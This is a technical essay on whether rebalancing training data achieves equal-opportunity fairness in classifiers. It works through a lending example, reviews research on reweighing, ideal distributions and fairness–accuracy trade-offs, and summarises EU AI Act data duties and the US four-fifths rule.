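| Group 1, repay | 80 | 1.9 | 152 | 3.13 | 250 |
| Group 1, default | 320 | 0.775 | 248 | 0.78 | 250 |

After reweighing, group 0 still has a total weight of 600 and group 1 a total of 400, but repayers now make up 38% of the weight in each group. Full balancing gives every cell a quarter of the total weight. This also equalises the base rates, at 50%, but it changes the overall share of repayers and the relative size of the groups.

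The choice affects what a model learns about an individual. Among real applicants with a good payment history, 75% repay in group 0 and 43% in group 1. The figure is 65% for both groups in the reweighed file and 75% for both in the fully balanced file.

Schrouff and colleagues list several ways to balance the data: discarding records from the larger cells, duplicating records in the smaller ones, drawing a new sample according to the weights, and counting some errors more heavily during training. For this lender, full balancing by discarding would keep only 80 records per cell and throw away 680 of the 1,000. Weighting keeps them all, but the 80 people in the smallest cell then count as 250, so anything unusual about one of them counts about three times as much.

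Reweighing does not alter the features. Sharma and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the feature distribution and for not guaranteeing that the most accurate model trained on the reweighed data will be fair. They give an example of an unfair distribution that reweighing leaves unchanged, but acknowledge that the method does well on standard benchmarks.

Kamiran and Calders claimed only that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data was "likely" to make less discriminatory predictions, and they tested this on unaltered data. Their largest experiment on American data used census records of 48,842 people, where the positive label meant an income above $50,000 a year. The base rate was 19.45 percentage points higher for men than for women. A classifier that gave each person the majority label of their seven nearest neighbours in the raw data had a gap in selection rates of 17.93 points.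 Training the same kind of classifier on data rebalanced by "preferential sampling" reduced the gap to 0.11 points.

Preferential sampling aims for the same balance between groups and labels as reweighing, but it duplicates and deletes the records closest to the borderline between the two classes. Reweighing gives the same weight to every record with the same group and label, and it generally removed less of the gap between groups. So two training files with the same balance can lead to noticeably different predictions.

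These experiments are weaker evidence about equal opportunity because they measured selection rates, and even a perfect classifier would have had a selection-rate gap of 19.45 points. The documentation for AIF360, a fairness toolkit for programmers, describes reweighing as a way to "ensure fairness before classification". That is accurate if "fairness" means equal base rates and the claim is taken to cover only the data before classification, not the classifier's predictions.

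### Why no dataset can make every classifier fair

A more ambitious goal is to clean the data so thoroughly that nobody could train an unfair model on them. Lechner and colleagues trace this idea to Zemel and co-authors, who hoped that a suitable representation (a transformed version of the features) would make any classification algorithm fair. A regulator could then release the transformed data without worrying about who used them.

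Lechner and colleagues call this "basically a futile effort". One reason is that the population may change, and any rule that approves some people and refuses others will be very unfair on some population. For example, the lender's model approves 252 repayers in group 0 and refuses 30 in group 1. If a branch had only applicants like these, its true positive rate would be 100% for group 0 and 0% for group 1, although neither the model nor anyone's features had changed. Real branches won't be this extreme, but their applicants do differ, and whoever prepared the data can't know in advance how.

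Suppose instead that the population is fixed and the lender must use a group-blind rule. For any set S of feature values, somebody could write a rule that approves exactly the people whose features fall in S. Keeping the equal-opportunity gap below some small number ε for every such rule means that

|Pr(X ∈ S | Y = 1, A = 0) − Pr(X ∈ S | Y = 1, A = 1)| ≤ ε for every S.

The largest possible value of the left-hand side is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The requirement therefore means that repayers in the two groups have nearly the same distribution of features. If the features include group membership, S can be "everyone in group 0", and the gap is 100 percentage points for any dataset.

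Sharma and colleagues consider it absurd to require near-identical groups. I think that is too strong for a single label, because the payment-history example meets the requirement for group-blind rules without being absurd. The requirement becomes hopeless to meet when the same data must serve a second purpose.

Say the lender also wants to predict who will move house within a year, and the features are good enough to predict both repayment and moving perfectly. One possible lending rule is to approve exactly the people who will move. For this rule to satisfy equalized odds, the share of repayers who move must be the same in both groups (call it u), and so must the share of defaulters who move (v). Repayment is likewise a possible predictor of moving, so movers must also repay at the same rate in both groups. With the lender's base rates, that requires

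0.5u / (0.5u + 0.5v) = 0.2u / (0.2u + 0.8v),

which holds only if u or v is zero. Either no repayers move or no defaulters do. The same calculation for people who stay put shows that either all repayers move or all defaulters do. Movers must then be exactly the repayers or exactly the defaulters, and predicting who moves is the original task over again.

Lechner and colleagues prove the general result that if group base rates differ for at least one of two labels, no representation can both allow perfect prediction of the two labels and make every classifier satisfy equalized odds for both. (Their statement omits the trivial exception in which one label is the opposite of the other.) The conflict can disappear if the groups have equal base rates for both labels. *Fair Representation* (2021) reaches more optimistic conclusions about tasks not specified in advance, but it offers an approximate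 guarantee when the fairness criteria conflict.

A workable definition of fair data must specify which models it covers. Lechner and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who might pick any classifier, from an accuracy-driven one, who picks the classifier with the fewest errors without considering fairness. To protect people from the accuracy-driven user, only the most accurate classifiers need to be fair. Sharma and colleagues' ideal distributions extend this requirement to the classifiers that are best however false positives and false negatives are weighted. Even then, Lechner and colleagues warn, a user who has only a sample may not find the best classifier, and the guarantee doesn't cover the one they find instead.

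### What the law asks of datasets and of decisions

European and American rules illustrate the difference between regulating data and regulating decisions.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that banks use to score people's credit. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes its requirement that training, validation and testing data be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* also requires them to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and to identify gaps in the data.

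The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article in July 2026 but left these duties in place. It moved the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for detecting and correcting bias into a new Article 4a, and extended that permission to more companies. The duties don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

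Freedom from errors corresponds roughly to correct labels. Representativeness is not one of the listed equalities and can conflict with them. The lender's original file represents its applicants, including their base rates of 50% and 20%, but a fully balanced file doesn't represent any lender's applicants. These provisions don't require equal base rates or set a true positive rate that a model must reach, so complying with them doesn't establish equal opportunity.

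The American four-fifths rule, by contrast, applies to decisions, and to hiring rather than lending. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. According to an article on Mondaq, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then show through a formal study that the procedure is job-related.

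This is a tolerant version of demographic parity, and a model can satisfy it without satisfying equal opportunity, or the reverse. If the lender were an employer, its original model would fail, because 16% is about a third of 50%. The repaired model would also fail, even though it satisfies equal opportunity, because it selects 44% of group 0 and only 24% of group 1. The lottery described earlier would pass because it selects 50% of each group, even though it approves every repayer in group 0 and only about half of those in group 1.

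The federal government is now abandoning the Guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect on 26 October and, as HR Daily Advisor reports, removed the department's only regulations containing the Guidelines.

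The disparate impact guidance that matters most to private employers comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose name is unrelated to Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but there seems to be no final rule yet.

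Even if the Guidelines were rescinded, Title VII would still provide for liability when a practice has a disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group without adequate justification. In a response to the Justice Department, summarised by Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders argue that Supreme Court decisions over many years support enforcing the disparate-impact provision as written. An employer could therefore still be sued over unequal selection rates after the four-fifths rule is gone.

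## How accuracy on balanced data limits the gap between groups

The case for rebalancing the lender's data has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The labels in the training data are correct.
2. Balancing changes only the sizes of the cells, the four combinations of group and label.
3. The model is accurate on the balanced data.
4. Therefore the model's equal-opportunity gap will be small when the lender uses it.

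A version of this argument can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Given the first two premises, the lender can apply true positive rates measured on the balanced file to real applicants. The third premise limits how far apart the two groups' rates can be, but the limit is useful only if the model makes very few errors.

### Reweighting does not change a model's true positive rates

Take a fixed model that approves a person with features x in group a with probability h(x, a). The probability is 0 or 1 unless the model uses a lottery. The true positive rate in group a is the sum, over all values of x, of

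P(X = x | Y = 1, A = a) · h(x, a).

Reweighting by cell gives every record in a cell the same weight. The weight multiplies both the number of repayers with features x and the total number of repayers in the group, so it cancels out of the first factor. The second factor is the model, which hasn't changed, so the true positive rate is the same before and after reweighting.

In the loan example, reweighing gives each of the 80 repayers in group 1 a weight of 1.9. The lender's existing model approves 50 of them, which is 62.5% both before weighting and after it (95 out of 152). The gap stays at 21.5 points whatever weight each cell gets. But the model's error rate rises from 14% on the original file to 16.4% after reweighing and 18.5% after full balancing, because the missed repayers in group 1 count for more.

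Balancing can therefore narrow the gap only if the lender retrains and gets a different model. The new model will have the same gap among real applicants as it has on the balanced file, as long as future repayers in each group have the same mix of features as those in the file.

The proof covers only methods that treat everyone in a cell alike. Preferential sampling and artificial records can change the mix of features within a cell. Discarding records at random preserves the mix on average, though not exactly in a small dataset. Massaging changes labels, so it can also violate the first premise, and true positive rates would then be calculated partly on the wrong people.

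### How large a gap a given error rate allows

Let e be the model's error rate on new cases with the balanced weights. (Error on the training records isn't enough, since a flexible model can memorise them.) Let p(a) be the positive cell's share of the total weight in group a, and m(a) the share of that cell that the model wrongly refuses. These refusals are only part of the total error, so

p(a) · m(a) ≤ e, which gives m(a) ≤ e / p(a).

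The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between m(0) and m(1). Neither can be negative, so the difference is at most the larger of the two:

gap ≤ e / (the smaller of p(0) and p(1)).

The table applies this to four versions of the loan file.

| File | Smaller positive cell | Largest possible gap at 5% error | Error needed to guarantee a gap of at most 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 0.625 | 0.16% |
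| Reweighed | 15.2% | 0.33 | 0.30% |
| Equal positive cells | 19% | 0.26 | 0.38% |
| Fully balanced | 25% | 0.20 | 0.5% |

The third file follows a scheme in *Balancing out Bias* (2021), which reweights people with a positive label until each group contributes the same total. Here the repayers in each group have a total weight of 190. The bound depends only on the smaller of these totals, so an equal split is best if the overall share of repayers must stay at 38%.

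No better bound is possible using only the total error and the cell sizes. Suppose the fully balanced file has 1,000 records and the model gets 50 wrong. If all 50 are repayers in group 1, the model refuses 20% of the repayers in that group and none in group 0, so the gap is exactly 0.20. If the errors are 25 repayers from each group, or are all defaulters, there is no gap.

The bound is useful when somebody reports only the overall accuracy. A lender whose test data includes labels and groups can measure the gap directly, and should measure it again whenever it changes the threshold. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that for a score with infinitely many possible values, equal error rates at any finite number of thresholds do not guarantee equal rates at the rest.

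Balancing makes overall accuracy more informative. A model that refuses every repayer in group 1 and makes no other mistakes is 92% accurate on the original file, despite a 100-point gap between groups. On the fully balanced file it is only 75% accurate, so training for accuracy penalizes that model much more.

Putting even more weight on repayers would tighten the bound further. If each group's repayers had 40% of the weight and its defaulters had 10%, a 5% error rate would guarantee a gap of at most 12.5 points. But approving everybody, which satisfies equal opportunity but is no use to a lender, would then be 80% accurate, and a mediocre model might do no better.

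### Being close to the best possible model

The lender can't get near 0.5% error, because under the earlier bell-curve assumptions the lowest possible error on the fully balanced file is about 16%. At that error rate, the bound allows a gap of 63 points. The best group-aware model on that file has no gap, because the same cut-off is best for both groups. This fairness doesn't depend on making few errors, so the bound can't account for it.

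More training data and a better algorithm can bring a model close to the best one that the features allow, even when the best one makes many errors. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied what follows from being close. They measure closeness by excess risk, which is a score's average loss minus that of the best score using both the features and the group. With squared loss (the squared difference between the score and the outcome, 0 or 1), they prove that

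average calibration error ≤ 4 · √(excess risk).

An excess risk of 0.0001 therefore guarantees that scores differ from actual repayment rates in each group by at most 4 percentage points on average. Accurate prediction produces calibration without a separate constraint.

Equal error rates do not. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap by comparing the average score of each cell with the average score of everyone who has the same label. They average the absolute differences over the population, and prove that

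separation gap ≥ C · Q − 2 · √(excess risk).

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the variance in the label that the features and the group leave unexplained. In the loan example, Q is 0.144 and, under the bell-curve assumptions, C is about 0.42. As the score approaches the best one, its calibration error shrinks to zero, but its separation gap can't fall below about 0.06. The separation gap is an average over all four cells, and the difference among repayers is larger, since their average score under the best model is about 78% in group 0 and 59% in group 1.

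The separation gap combines both labels, so equal opportunity could hold even when the gap has a positive lower bound, provided all of the difference is among defaulters. The bound is still a good reason not to expect equal true positive rates from accuracy alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the same census data as Kamiran and Calders, using logistic regression to predict who had a high income. With more training examples, the model's loss and its violation of sufficiency fell, but its separation gap did not. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. Leaving group membership out of the inputs made the scores only slightly less calibrated, so a group-blind model can show the same pattern.

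Their guarantee of calibration requires a score close to the best possible one, which is hard for a real model to achieve. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement for neural networks. It proves that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, the network with the lowest squared loss for its size is approximately calibrated on every large enough group that a smaller network can identify. The theorem doesn't establish that ordinary training finds such a network, and it doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

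Calibrated scores don't fully determine the decisions made from them. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that classifiers satisfying sufficiency can violate equalized odds to different degrees. It gives a way to find the one with the smallest violation, which is often about as accurate as the most accurate of them.

### Equal base rates are not enough

Joint balancing makes the base rates equal, so Q becomes zero and Liu and colleagues' lower bound disappears. This is an argument for balancing, since it removes one cause of unequal error rates. Another cause remains if the features predict the label better in one group than in the other.

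van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives an example with four equal cells. Suppose the lender sees a single yes-or-no signal about each applicant. In group 0 the signal always matches the label, and in group 1 it is wrong 10% of the time. The most accurate rule is to follow the signal, which gives a total error of 5%. It refuses no repayers in group 0 and 10% of them in group 1. The 10-point gap is half of what the bound allows. If the signal were instead wrong 5% of the time in both groups, the total error would be the same and there would be no gap.

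van Rooyen proves that a rule using only this signal can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring the signal, which makes it wrong half the time. The calculation for repayers alone leads to the same requirement, so equal opportunity is just as costly. A group-aware lender has a much cheaper option. It can refuse a random 10% of applicants in group 0 who have a good signal, which closes the gap and raises the total error from 5% to 7.5%. Nobody in group 1 benefits from this.

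*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) changes the features as well as the weights. It trains a model to minimise the balanced error rate, the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which counts the two labels equally however common each is. It also transforms the features so that, among people with the same label, they are distributed similarly in both groups. If the distributions match exactly and the classifier uses only these features, it satisfies equalized odds. In experiments on balanced data, the method gave a better trade-off between usefulness and fairness than existing methods of this type. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised accuracy between the groups, but its predictions became less useful.

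### When equal opportunity rules out useful predictions

Randomly refusing some applicants works for van Rooyen's group-aware lender, but it is not always worthwhile. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) call a classifier non-trivial if it is more accurate than both approving everyone and refusing everyone. They prove that for some populations no non-trivial classifier satisfies equal opportunity, even if it can use group membership and randomize its decisions.

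Their numerical example translates into 800 loan applicants:

| | Applicants | Would repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, weak history | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Group 0, strong history | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Group 1, weak history | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Group 1, strong history | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Approving everyone is correct 65% of the time. The most accurate rule refuses only the people in group 0 with a weak history, and is correct about 69% of the time. But it approves 75 of the 210 people in group 0 who would repay, or 36%, and all of those in group 1, a gap of 64 percentage points.

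To close that gap, the lender would have to refuse the same share of repayers in group 1. Most people in that group would repay whatever their history, so each refusal would probably be a mistake. The accuracy lost through these refusals would exceed the accuracy gained by refusing people in group 0. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity is therefore to approve everybody.

Full balancing doesn't avoid the problem. On the fully balanced version of this file, the most accurate rule is to approve people with a strong history in both groups and refuse the rest. It approves 36% of repayers in group 0 and 52% in group 1, so the gap falls from 64 points to 16. But among the actual 800 applicants, the rule is right only 56% of the time, worse than approving everybody. Its error on the balanced file is about 43%, far too high for the bound to limit the gap.

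The populations in the table are somewhat special because nobody in group 1 has a chance of a positive label below 50%. Pinzón and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy are compatible if each group includes some people whose chance is above 50% and some whose chance is below it. The original loan example meets this condition under the bell-curve assumptions, and there the repaired model is about 85% accurate, compared with 62% for refusing everybody. *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and characterises the conditions under which the two goals are compatible.

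The conflict also depends on uncertainty. If the features and the group completely determine the label, the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no mistakes and has no gap. Hardt and colleagues wrote that their criterion is "easier to achieve the more accurate the predictor", which is true near perfect accuracy, where the bound forces the gap towards zero. But when two models are both imperfect, the more accurate one can have a larger gap, and in this example its gap is much larger.

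### Finding out why a gap remains

A lender with a gap needs to know whether more data would help. Chen and colleagues show that the bias, variance and noise in a model's errors can be separated for missed positives alone. The average gap over many possible training files is then

|(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|,

where each difference is between the two groups. The terms can cancel, so a small gap may mean only that a model type suits one group badly while the features suit the other badly.

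Chen and colleagues tried this on census data with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, again predicting incomes above $50,000. It missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women, though the figure for women was uncertain by about 6 points either way. The gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extending the trend, they estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data from the same source. A lender that accepted less accurate predictions to close the gap at 1,000 records might therefore have been fixing a problem that more data would have partly solved.

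The remaining gap was wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but only 16% of the men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

Their hospital data support the point that equal base rates are not enough. A model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Its error rates for Hispanic and black patients were very different, even though the two groups had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%). *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) later built on the same kind of decomposition to analyse image classifiers.

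Chen and colleagues base their advice to measure more variables on a proof that, if the noise differs between groups, no model can have a zero gap on average without new information or more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal classifier. But this noise depends on base rates as well as on how informative the features are. In the bell-curve version of the loan example, the noise term for missed repayers is 16% in group 0 and 38% in group 1 only because the base rates differ.

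Balancing can close this gap without new features, but it does so by moving the model away from the most accurate rule for real applicants, and Chen and colleagues would count that departure as bias. For this lender, the best cut-off on the fully balanced data is group 0's original one, so balancing lowers accuracy by the same two points as applying that cut-off to both groups directly.

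## When the most accurate model satisfies equal opportunity exactly

On the lender's fully balanced file, the most accurate group-aware model has no equal-opportunity gap, even though about 16% of its decisions are wrong. Sharma and colleagues worked out which properties of a distribution give the most accurate model no gap. These properties explain why balancing works in the loan example and why it can fail elsewhere.

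### Fair whatever the mistakes cost

A distribution is called ideal if the classifier with the lowest expected cost on it is exactly fair, no matter what costs are assigned to false positives and false negatives. The classifier may use group membership. The definition covers every set of costs because whoever prepares the data may not know how a later user, such as a lender, will weigh a default against a lost customer.

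Satisfying equal opportunity at one set of costs is much easier, and can happen by accident. In the bell-curve version of the loan example, the base rates are 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. Suppose the features predict repayment better in group 1, with repayers and defaulters 2.94 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 in group 0. If a default costs as much as a lost customer, the best model approves 84% of repayers in each group, because the better information exactly offsets the lower base rate. If a default costs four times as much, the best model approves 62% of repayers in group 0 and 70% in group 1.

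Requiring equal true positive rates at every threshold rules out such accidents, but it also implies more than equal opportunity. Repayers in both groups must then have the same distribution of repayment chances. Among people with a 70% chance of repaying, there are three defaulters for every seven repayers, whichever group they belong to. Each level of risk has a fixed ratio like this, so the two groups must also have the same number of defaulters per repayer, both at each level and overall.

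As long as nobody is certain to default, the groups must therefore also have equal base rates and equal false positive rates. A distribution that is ideal for equal opportunity is then also ideal for equalized odds and demographic parity. Because the lender's real applicants have base rates of 50% and 20%, they can't form an ideal distribution under the bell-curve assumptions, however informative the features are.

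### Conditions for one normally distributed feature

Suppose there is a single feature, and it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each of the four cells. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the average among people with positive and negative labels in a group, and σ₁ and σ₀ for the standard deviations. Sharma and colleagues prove that the distribution is ideal if and only if three quantities are the same in both groups:

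- the standardised distance, (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁
- the ratio of spreads, σ₁/σ₀
- the base rate.

(Strictly, the sign of the distance doesn't matter. If repayers scored above defaulters in one group and equally far below them in the other, a group-aware model could allow for that.)

The groups' average scores can differ. Suppose repayers in group 0 average 70 and defaulters 50, with a standard deviation of 10. In group 1, repayers average 45 and defaulters 35, with a standard deviation of 5. The standardised distance is 2 in both groups. If half of each group would repay, the most accurate model approves people above 60 in group 0 and above 40 in group 1, which means it approves 84% of repayers in each group.

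The ratio of spreads matters because it affects where the two bell curves overlap. Suppose the defaulters in one group average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the repayers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Very high scores come mostly from defaulters, because their scores are more scattered. If half the group repays, the most accurate rule approves only people who score between about 0.8 and 4.6. It approves 89% of repayers and 34% of defaulters. If both standard deviations were 1, the most accurate rule would approve 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters.

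The paper gives a matrix version of the same conditions for data with several features. Meeting these matrix conditions guarantees that the most accurate classifier is fair, but some distributions that don't meet them also have a fair classifier.

Reweighing can meet only the condition on base rates, because it doesn't change the averages and standard deviations in each cell. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their method, which changes the features themselves, as a second stage after reweighing.

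### Two cases with the same counts and different gaps

In the bell-curve version of the loan example, the most accurate model violates equal opportunity only because the base rates differ. Both standard deviations are 1, and repayers lie 2 units above defaulters in both groups. Any balancing that equalises the base rates therefore produces an ideal distribution, but the accuracy lost on real applicants depends on the balancing method.

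| Training data | True positive rate, group 0 / group 1 | Error on real applicants, group 0 / group 1 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.841 / 0.621 | 15.9% / 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Reweighed, base rates of 38% | 0.775 / 0.775 | 16.6% / 13.0% | 15.2% |
| Fully balanced, base rates of 50% | 0.841 / 0.841 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 15.9% |

Full balancing closes the gap by raising group 1's true positive rate to group 0's level. This also raises group 1's error rate from about 11% to 16%, and nearly all of the added errors are loans to people who default. Reweighing adds less error overall, although it approves fewer of the people in group 0 who would repay.

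Reweighing gives the lender the same decisions as Hardt and colleagues' repair, which also approved about 77% of repayers. Equal opportunity here means using the same cut-off for everybody. The best such cut-off is the one suited to the overall base rate of 38%, and reweighing gives each group that base rate.

Now suppose all four cells are the same size and every standard deviation is 1, but the average repayer is 2 units above the average defaulter in group 0 and only 1 unit above in group 1. The best cut-off in each group is halfway between the two averages. It is 1 unit below the average repayer in group 0 and half a unit below in group 1, so the true positive rates are 0.841 and 0.691. Reweighing changes nothing because the cells are already equal in size, so the gap of 0.15 remains.

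The lender could give group 1's repayers extra weight until the model approves repayers in both groups at the same rate. This raises the base rate in group 1's training data to about 62%, and the model then approves half of the group's defaulters, compared with 16% in group 0. The rates also match only while a default and a lost customer cost the same. If a default cost four times as much, the best model on this data would approve 62% of repayers in group 0 and 35% in group 1.

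Reweighting the four cells cannot make this second population ideal, because that requires features that are equally informative about both groups. Whether they are depends on what the lender measures.

### Searching for the nearest ideal distribution

If the features aren't equally informative, Sharma and colleagues propose changing them as little as possible until they are. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. When the cell sizes stay fixed and every cell follows a bell curve, each cell contributes its share of the population times

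(μ̃ − μ)²/(2σ²) + (σ̃² − σ²)/(2σ²) + ln(σ/σ̃),

where μ̃ and σ̃ are the new average and standard deviation. The search looks for the smallest total that satisfies the conditions for an ideal distribution.

One version, which the paper calls affirmative action, changes only the disadvantaged group. The conditions then require that group's standard deviations, and the distance between its averages, to be γ times those of the other group. For any γ, a formula gives the best averages, and the best γ is the positive solution of a quadratic equation. In the second loan case the equation is 4γ² − γ − 2 = 0, so γ is about 0.84. In group 1, the repayers' average rises from 1 to 1.34, the defaulters' average falls by 0.34, and both standard deviations shrink from 1 to 0.84. The standardised distance is now 2, as in group 0.

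The other version changes all four cells. It can stay closer to the original data, but the problem may have several local solutions, so the paper tries many values of γ and keeps the best.

The same work appears in a doctoral thesis, Sharma (2026), in *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions*, which gives these results for one simulated population:

| Change to the features | Lowest possible error | Equal-opportunity gap | KL divergence |
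|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged group only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All four cells | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Matching the two groups' averages | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

In theory the gap should be zero for both ideal distributions, so the gaps of 0.01 and 0.03 presumably come from the numerical search. Matching the groups' overall averages, a common and simpler correction, slightly widened the gap. That isn't surprising, because equal averages don't make repayers and defaulters equally easy to tell apart in both groups.

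The thesis measures the lender's error on the altered population, where people with positive and negative labels barely overlap. The error falls from 6% to almost nothing there, but real people still overlap as much as before, so the drop doesn't show that the lender gets both fairness and accuracy in practice.

### Altered records and unaltered applicants

In the second loan case, repayers in group 1 average 1.34 and defaulters −0.34 after the nearest ideal change, so the best cut-off is 0.5. The best cut-off was also 0.5 before the change, when the averages were 1 and 0. A lender that trained on the ideal distribution would therefore make the same decisions about real applicants as one that trained on the original data. The gap would be zero in the altered data but 15 points among the next applicants.

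Sharma and colleagues do give a guarantee for the original population. They state that if D is the KL divergence between the two populations, the classifier's error differs between them by at most √(2D), and its equal-opportunity gap on the original population is at most √(8D). In the example, D is about 0.0425, so the second bound allows a gap of about 58 percentage points.

As printed, that second bound fails for small groups. If group 1 made up only 2% of the population, D would fall to 0.0017 and the bound to 12 points, but the gap would still be 15 points. The proof assumes that a small change in the whole population changes one group's true positive rate only slightly, but a small group can change completely without changing the whole population much. If only one group's features change, a correct bound is √(D/(2q)), where q is the share of the population that is in that group and has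 a positive label. This gives 29 points for the example, whatever the size of the group.

Changing the applicants' features as well as the training records would avoid the mismatch, but the lender can't do it. The change moves repayers up and defaulters down, and the lender doesn't know which applicants will repay, since that is what the model is meant to predict.

The change is easier to defend when it corrects faulty measurements. If the credit bureau doesn't record rent, as in the earlier example, the altered dataset could describe what complete records would have shown. A lender would need evidence about the missing rent payments to know whether it does, because the search only finds the smallest change that meets the conditions. If repayment in group 1 really is harder to predict, for example because incomes there are less stable, the altered records don't match the real people in the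 data.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The paper's experiments use simulated bell curves and the internal representations of language models, not tables of real people's records such as loan files.

The main experiment with a language model uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web with each person's profession and gender. The model, Llama-2 7B, turns each biography into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the profession from those numbers. For each profession, the gap is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly.

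Sharma and colleagues estimated the average and spread of the numbers in the representations for each combination of profession and gender, calculated the ideal values, and stretched and shifted the representations to match. To keep the calculation manageable, they treated the numbers as independent of one another. They used the profession with the smallest initial gap as a reference point for the rest.

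All the methods compared had about the same accuracy, between 0.77 and 0.79. The paper reports that the new method reduced the gap in every profession. In many professions it did at least as well as the existing methods LEACE, which removes information about gender from the representations, and MiMiC, which matches the averages and spreads of the two groups. The paper shows the sizes of the gaps only in a chart, without error bars, and explains that limited computing power allowed only a few runs.

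This evidence is encouraging but modest. The formulas give a separate stretch and shift for each profession and gender, but the classifier has to predict a new biography's profession. The paper leaves the details of adjusting new biographies to its code. The accuracy figures suggest that the true professions were not used to adjust the test biographies, since that would probably have raised accuracy well above that of the other methods.

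A smaller experiment steered another language model towards writing joyful film reviews, with comedy and horror as the two groups. Steering worked less well for horror. Moving the horror reviews part of the way towards the calculated ideal helped, but moving them further made the steering less effective.

### Is the trade-off real?

The idea that fairness and accuracy can be compatible on some ideal distribution is older. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, argued that the conflict usually comes from features that are noisier for a disadvantaged group. They imagine a hidden "construct space" of people's true abilities, in which the most accurate classifier is also fair. Test scores and credit records measure those abilities imperfectly. The paper assumes that the labels are correct.

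They call a group more separable when its positive and negative cases are easier to tell apart. They measure this by Chernoff information, which approximates how quickly the lowest possible error falls as two distributions move apart. For two bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and averages d units apart, Chernoff information equals d²/8. They prove that, with equal base rates, the best classifier for each group also meets their version of equal opportunity if the groups are equally separable. If the groups aren't, making the decisions fair must reduce accuracy for at least one of them.

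In their exam example, unqualified students in the advantaged group score 0 on average and qualified students score 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Each set of scores has a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. They fail 2.3% of the advantaged group's qualified students and 6.7% of the disadvantaged group's. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 closes this gap, but 16% of its unqualified students then pass, and its error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's pass mark to 2.5 also closes the gap, by failing more of that group's qualified students.

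Dutta and colleagues then show that a pass mark of 2 for everybody would be the most accurate rule in a hypothetical population where unqualified students in the disadvantaged group average 0 instead of 1. In that population, the fair rule has an error of only 2.3% in both groups, and the trade-off disappears. They prove that such a population always exists in their setting, and conclude that accuracy on biased data is a poor measure of performance.

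Their construction changes only the people with negative labels and places them so that the best rule in the ideal world is also fair to real people. This distinguishes it from the nearest ideal distribution, as the second loan case shows.

| Group 1's training data | Repayers' average | Defaulters' average | Cut-off learned | Real repayers approved | Real defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
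| Unaltered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Nearest ideal distribution | 1.34 | −0.34 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Dutta and colleagues' construction | 1 | −1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |

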